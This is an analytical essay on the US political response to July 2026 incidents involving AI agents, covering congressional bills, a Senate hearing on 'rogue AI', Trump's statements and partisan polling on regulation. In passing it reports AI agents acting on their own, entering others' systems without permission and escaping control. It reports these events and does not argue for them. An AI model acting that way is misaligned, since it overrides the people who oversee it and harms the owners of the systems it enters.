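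Party leaders took a little action, which is better evidence of a change. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate majority, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI bill that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, praised Trahan's work. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. But as of September 15, Thune and Klobuchar had still not released their bill. Thune told reporters he would see "if it gets any traction."

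Roll Call reported that neither party had settled on a plan and that no bill seemed to have enough support to pass. Ted Cruz, who was also working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill, hoped to bring AI legislation before the Commerce Committee but was unsure whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and rejected preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth.

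The coalition looked stronger outside the Capitol. On the same day, Trahan spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, which also featured Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Few other causes could have put those two on the same program. Still, agreeing that Congress should act is much easier than agreeing on a bill. Ten days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers agreed little on what to do.

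Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, made a House vote before the election very unlikely. He told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Two days later he said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." The House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day, and Johnson signaled that it would do nothing on AI before then. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, so even a bill with plenty of support in both parties may never get a vote.

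### Hawley's hearing

On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on "rogue AI." Hawley said OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents there had been, because companies may never report many of them.

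Hawley suggested making AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices might cover some cases, but that a clearer law would spare the courts a lot of confusion. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that companies would pay even if they had not been careless.

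Liability has some political advantages. It needs no new regulator, so it avoids part of the parties' old argument about federal power, and it appeals to populists who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley. But AI companies would resist it, and California's SB 53 passed without the liability provisions of its predecessor. Liability is also better at punishing a catastrophe than preventing one, because a company could not pay for damage much larger than its own value.

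The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." If the group won, the order would bind OpenAI without a vote in Congress, but it would not apply to any other developer.

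Senators at the hearing disagreed about China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, whose government tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### Trump's posts and the later softening

Trump dismissed the staff warnings on social media on September 14. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX," and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies.

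Prosecutors can already charge people with computer crimes, and regulators can act against companies that deceive customers. But these powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and none clearly lets an agency require tests before a company releases a frontier model.

Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. But he wanted the industry to first work out how to regulate itself and what it would need to punish firms that broke the rules. Congress could then "codify some of them."

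Around the start of October, Trump announced that several major AI developers had voluntarily agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreement included no consequences for companies that broke it, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report. On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Reuters reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

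Trump had moved from denying the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but had not accepted binding rules. This shift could still help the coalition a little, because Republicans in Congress can now support modest guardrails without contradicting him on whether the danger is real. The voluntary principles could also help, because companies that have agreed to outside audits will find it harder to claim that audits are impossible, and Congress could write the principles into law, as Tillis suggested. But opponents can just as easily cite the principles as proof that no law is needed.

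### No binding federal rule by December

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, which gives Lieu's proposed committee a real chance. But by early December 2026 the federal government had adopted no new binding rule on how companies test or release frontier models. Congress had passed none before the election, and Trump had offered only voluntary measures.

The states had not filled the gap either. AEI's October list of frontier AI laws still included only those of California, New York and Illinois, and the chatbot laws that California and New York adopted that fall had little to do with the July incidents. Few states could have responded before 2027, because most state legislatures finish their work by early summer.

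Four and a half months is also a short time to wait for a law. Regulators took 17 months to adopt their main rule after Three Mile Island, and even the 1938 drug law, which Congress had been debating for years, took eight months. The lack of a law by December is therefore weak evidence that a near miss cannot lead to one. Republican leaders' reaction is more discouraging for the coalition, since they had time to bring a bill to a vote in September and chose not to.

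### What Democrats and Republicans told pollsters

Navigator Research appears to be the only pollster that asked the same question about regulation before and after the incidents and published the answers from both parties. Several others asked similar questions, which allow rougher comparisons.

A YouGov survey of 1,559 adult citizens on July 25–27, days after OpenAI's disclosure, found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (*Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*, 2026). Two months later, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican registered voters wanted stricter government regulation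 of AI, according to 商傳媒.

Another survey asked 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16 about their top priority for AI. Among Democrats, 80% chose safety and 10% chose innovation, compared with 73% and 18% of Republicans. The figures come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet that lists no pollster or sponsor. An advocacy group may have paid for the survey, so it deserves less weight than the others.

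| Subject of the question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation to limit AI's harm | Navigator Research, December 2025 | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 63% to 74% (+11) | 59% to 61% (+2) |
| Too little regulation, or a wish for stricter rules | Annenberg, June–July | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% to 80% (0) | 58% to 61% (+3) |
| Safety or the public interest ahead of innovation | Fox News, May | *Trump and AI*, September | 83% to 80% (−3) | 77% to 73% (−4) |
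| Very concerned about AI, or risks very serious | Quinnipiac, March | YouGov, September | 49% to 53% (+4) | 28% to 29% (+1) |
| AI moving too quickly | YouGov, late July | AP-NORC, late September | 68% to 76% (+8) | 56% to 54% (−2) |

Only the Navigator comparison repeats a question exactly. The others mix pollsters, wordings and types of respondent, so a difference of a few points isn't evidence that opinion changed. The last comparison also starts after OpenAI's disclosure, so it can only show what changed between late July and late September.

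Even so, the Republican figures change by at most 4 points in either direction, which sampling error and different wording could easily produce. The Democratic figures rise by 8 to 11 points in two comparisons and change little in the other three. If the near misses and the warnings affected voters' views on regulation at all, they probably affected Democrats more.

The Navigator results suggest that Democrats very likely became keener on regulation, but it is less certain that the partisan gap widened. If each poll included about 400 people from each party, the margin of error is about 4.9 points for one party in one poll and about 6.9 points (4.9 × √2) for a change between two polls. The Democrats' rise of 11 points is larger than that, and the Republicans' rise of 2 is much smaller. The gap between the parties grew by 9 points, slightly less than the margin of about 9.8 points (4.9 × √4)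 for a change in the gap.

A longer trend supports this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures are based on self-described ideology, not party, and the rise among liberals could have come at any time in those three years. If liberals and conservatives continue to diverge, politicians may start to treat fear of AI as a liberal cause.

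### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Most Republican voters have so far not followed Trump's lead after his "hoax" posts. In the *Trump and AI* survey, which began the day after the posts, Republicans chose safety over innovation by about four to one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks later, a clear majority of Republicans wanted stricter rules.

Republicans also viewed Trump more favorably than his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. Each party seems to have made up about a third of the sample, so the margin of error for each would be about 7 points, far too small to explain the 37-point gap.

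The undecided 42% are a reason for caution. People with no opinion of the president's AI policy probably missed the cue or didn't connect it with rules on AI. They could still side with Trump if he campaigned against a particular bill. One or two days is also little time for a social media post to reach people who don't follow politics closely, and the question about safety didn't mention Trump.

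The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that Republican voters put little pressure on the president to act. About a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration did not take AI's risks seriously enough, while 61% wanted stricter regulation. At least 28% of Republicans (61 − 33) must therefore have wanted stricter rules without faulting the administration on this.

Other voters were harsher. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI in a November Reuters/Ipsos survey. Trump's softer tone had apparently won over few people by then.

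### Safety or a lead over China

Voters were more divided over competition with China than over the danger of AI. In a September Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially likely to value leading other countries in AI. AP-NORC likewise found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while the parties differed more over competing with other countries.

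In April, Change Research had found that a majority of voters favored stricter rules even if China might take the lead. That majority may not have shrunk by September, since Change Research asked about regulation and Politico asked about slowing down. A voter can accept safety tests but refuse to let American companies fall behind. A bill that sounds like a slowdown will probably lose more Republicans than Democrats, so supporters of mandatory testing would be wise to present it as necessary for staying ahead safely.

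Most people wanted AI development to slow down when pollsters didn't mention a rival. In a September Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 47% of adults said AI companies should slow down, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

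The July incidents involved AI agents acting on their own, but they did not make rogue agents the public's main fear. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The incidents may have raised that 33% from something lower.

### Why nobody can separate the causes

Between Annenberg's survey in the early summer and the polls of late September, voters could have heard about the July incidents, the staff warnings, Trump's posts and an election campaign in which data centers had become a major issue. The September polls cannot show which of these mattered. The Navigator comparison is even harder to interpret because it also covers the ten months in which Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and opposition to data centers surged.

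The events also influenced one another. Trump posted in response to the staff warnings, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents in a letter they sent a week after the warnings. Democrats may have come to support regulation more strongly because they feared AI more, or because they disliked a president who opposed regulation. An election campaign would strengthen the second motive.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September, so neither the incidents nor the warnings seem to have shifted people's general view of AI much. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That was the highest figure since the question was first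 asked in March. Both readings came after the July disclosure, so the warnings are a likelier cause of the rise than the incidents, but sampling error could also explain a change of 3 points.

Judgments of Trump's handling of AI moved more. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% of adults thought he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March. The poll came out on September 14, the day of the "hoax" posts, so the posts can't explain the rise. The July incidents might explain it, but so might anger about data centers or a general decline in Trump's popularity.

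The timing is slightly better evidence about Congress than about voters. If the July incidents had been enough to move lawmakers, a burst of new activity would probably have come in late July or August. It came in September, within days of the staff warnings. However, Congress takes most of August off, so members may have waited until they were back in Washington. The incidents may also have made the warnings more persuasive, because an engineer who warns that AI could escape control is easier to believe when an AI system has recently done so.

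A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the July incidents on support for AI guardrails. Researchers could describe the incidents to a random half of participants, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about existential risk, and compare the two groups' support within each party. This would work best with people who had not already heard about the incidents, and there are fewer of them every month.

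### Did the near misses revive the coalition?

An optimist could argue that a near miss was enough to revive the coalition. Although no serious harm had occurred, lawmakers of both parties pressed for votes, the Senate's Republican leader was working with a Democrat on a bill, and a president who had called the danger a hoax was talking about guardrails two months later.

The coalition still had substantial support in July. A majority of Republican voters probably already wanted more regulation, most Republican legislators in Illinois had just voted for a frontier AI law, and the main federal bills already existed, at least in draft. The word "revive" describes what happened to the bills better than what happened to voter support. Solender writes that the warnings "breathed new life" into existing proposals, and credits people inside the industry. If that is right, the coalition may depend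 less on incidents than on insiders willing to speak publicly, who can do so before anything goes wrong.

The record up to early December fits the more pessimistic view that the near misses raised attention without producing a law. A serious harm might not have produced one either. Solender points out that the parties in Congress now tend to cooperate after crises, and cites the large bipartisan laws passed after the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A disaster might well have forced Johnson to allow a vote, but it would not have settled whether a federal law should override state laws, the dispute that helped block a privacy law for years after the Equifax breach.
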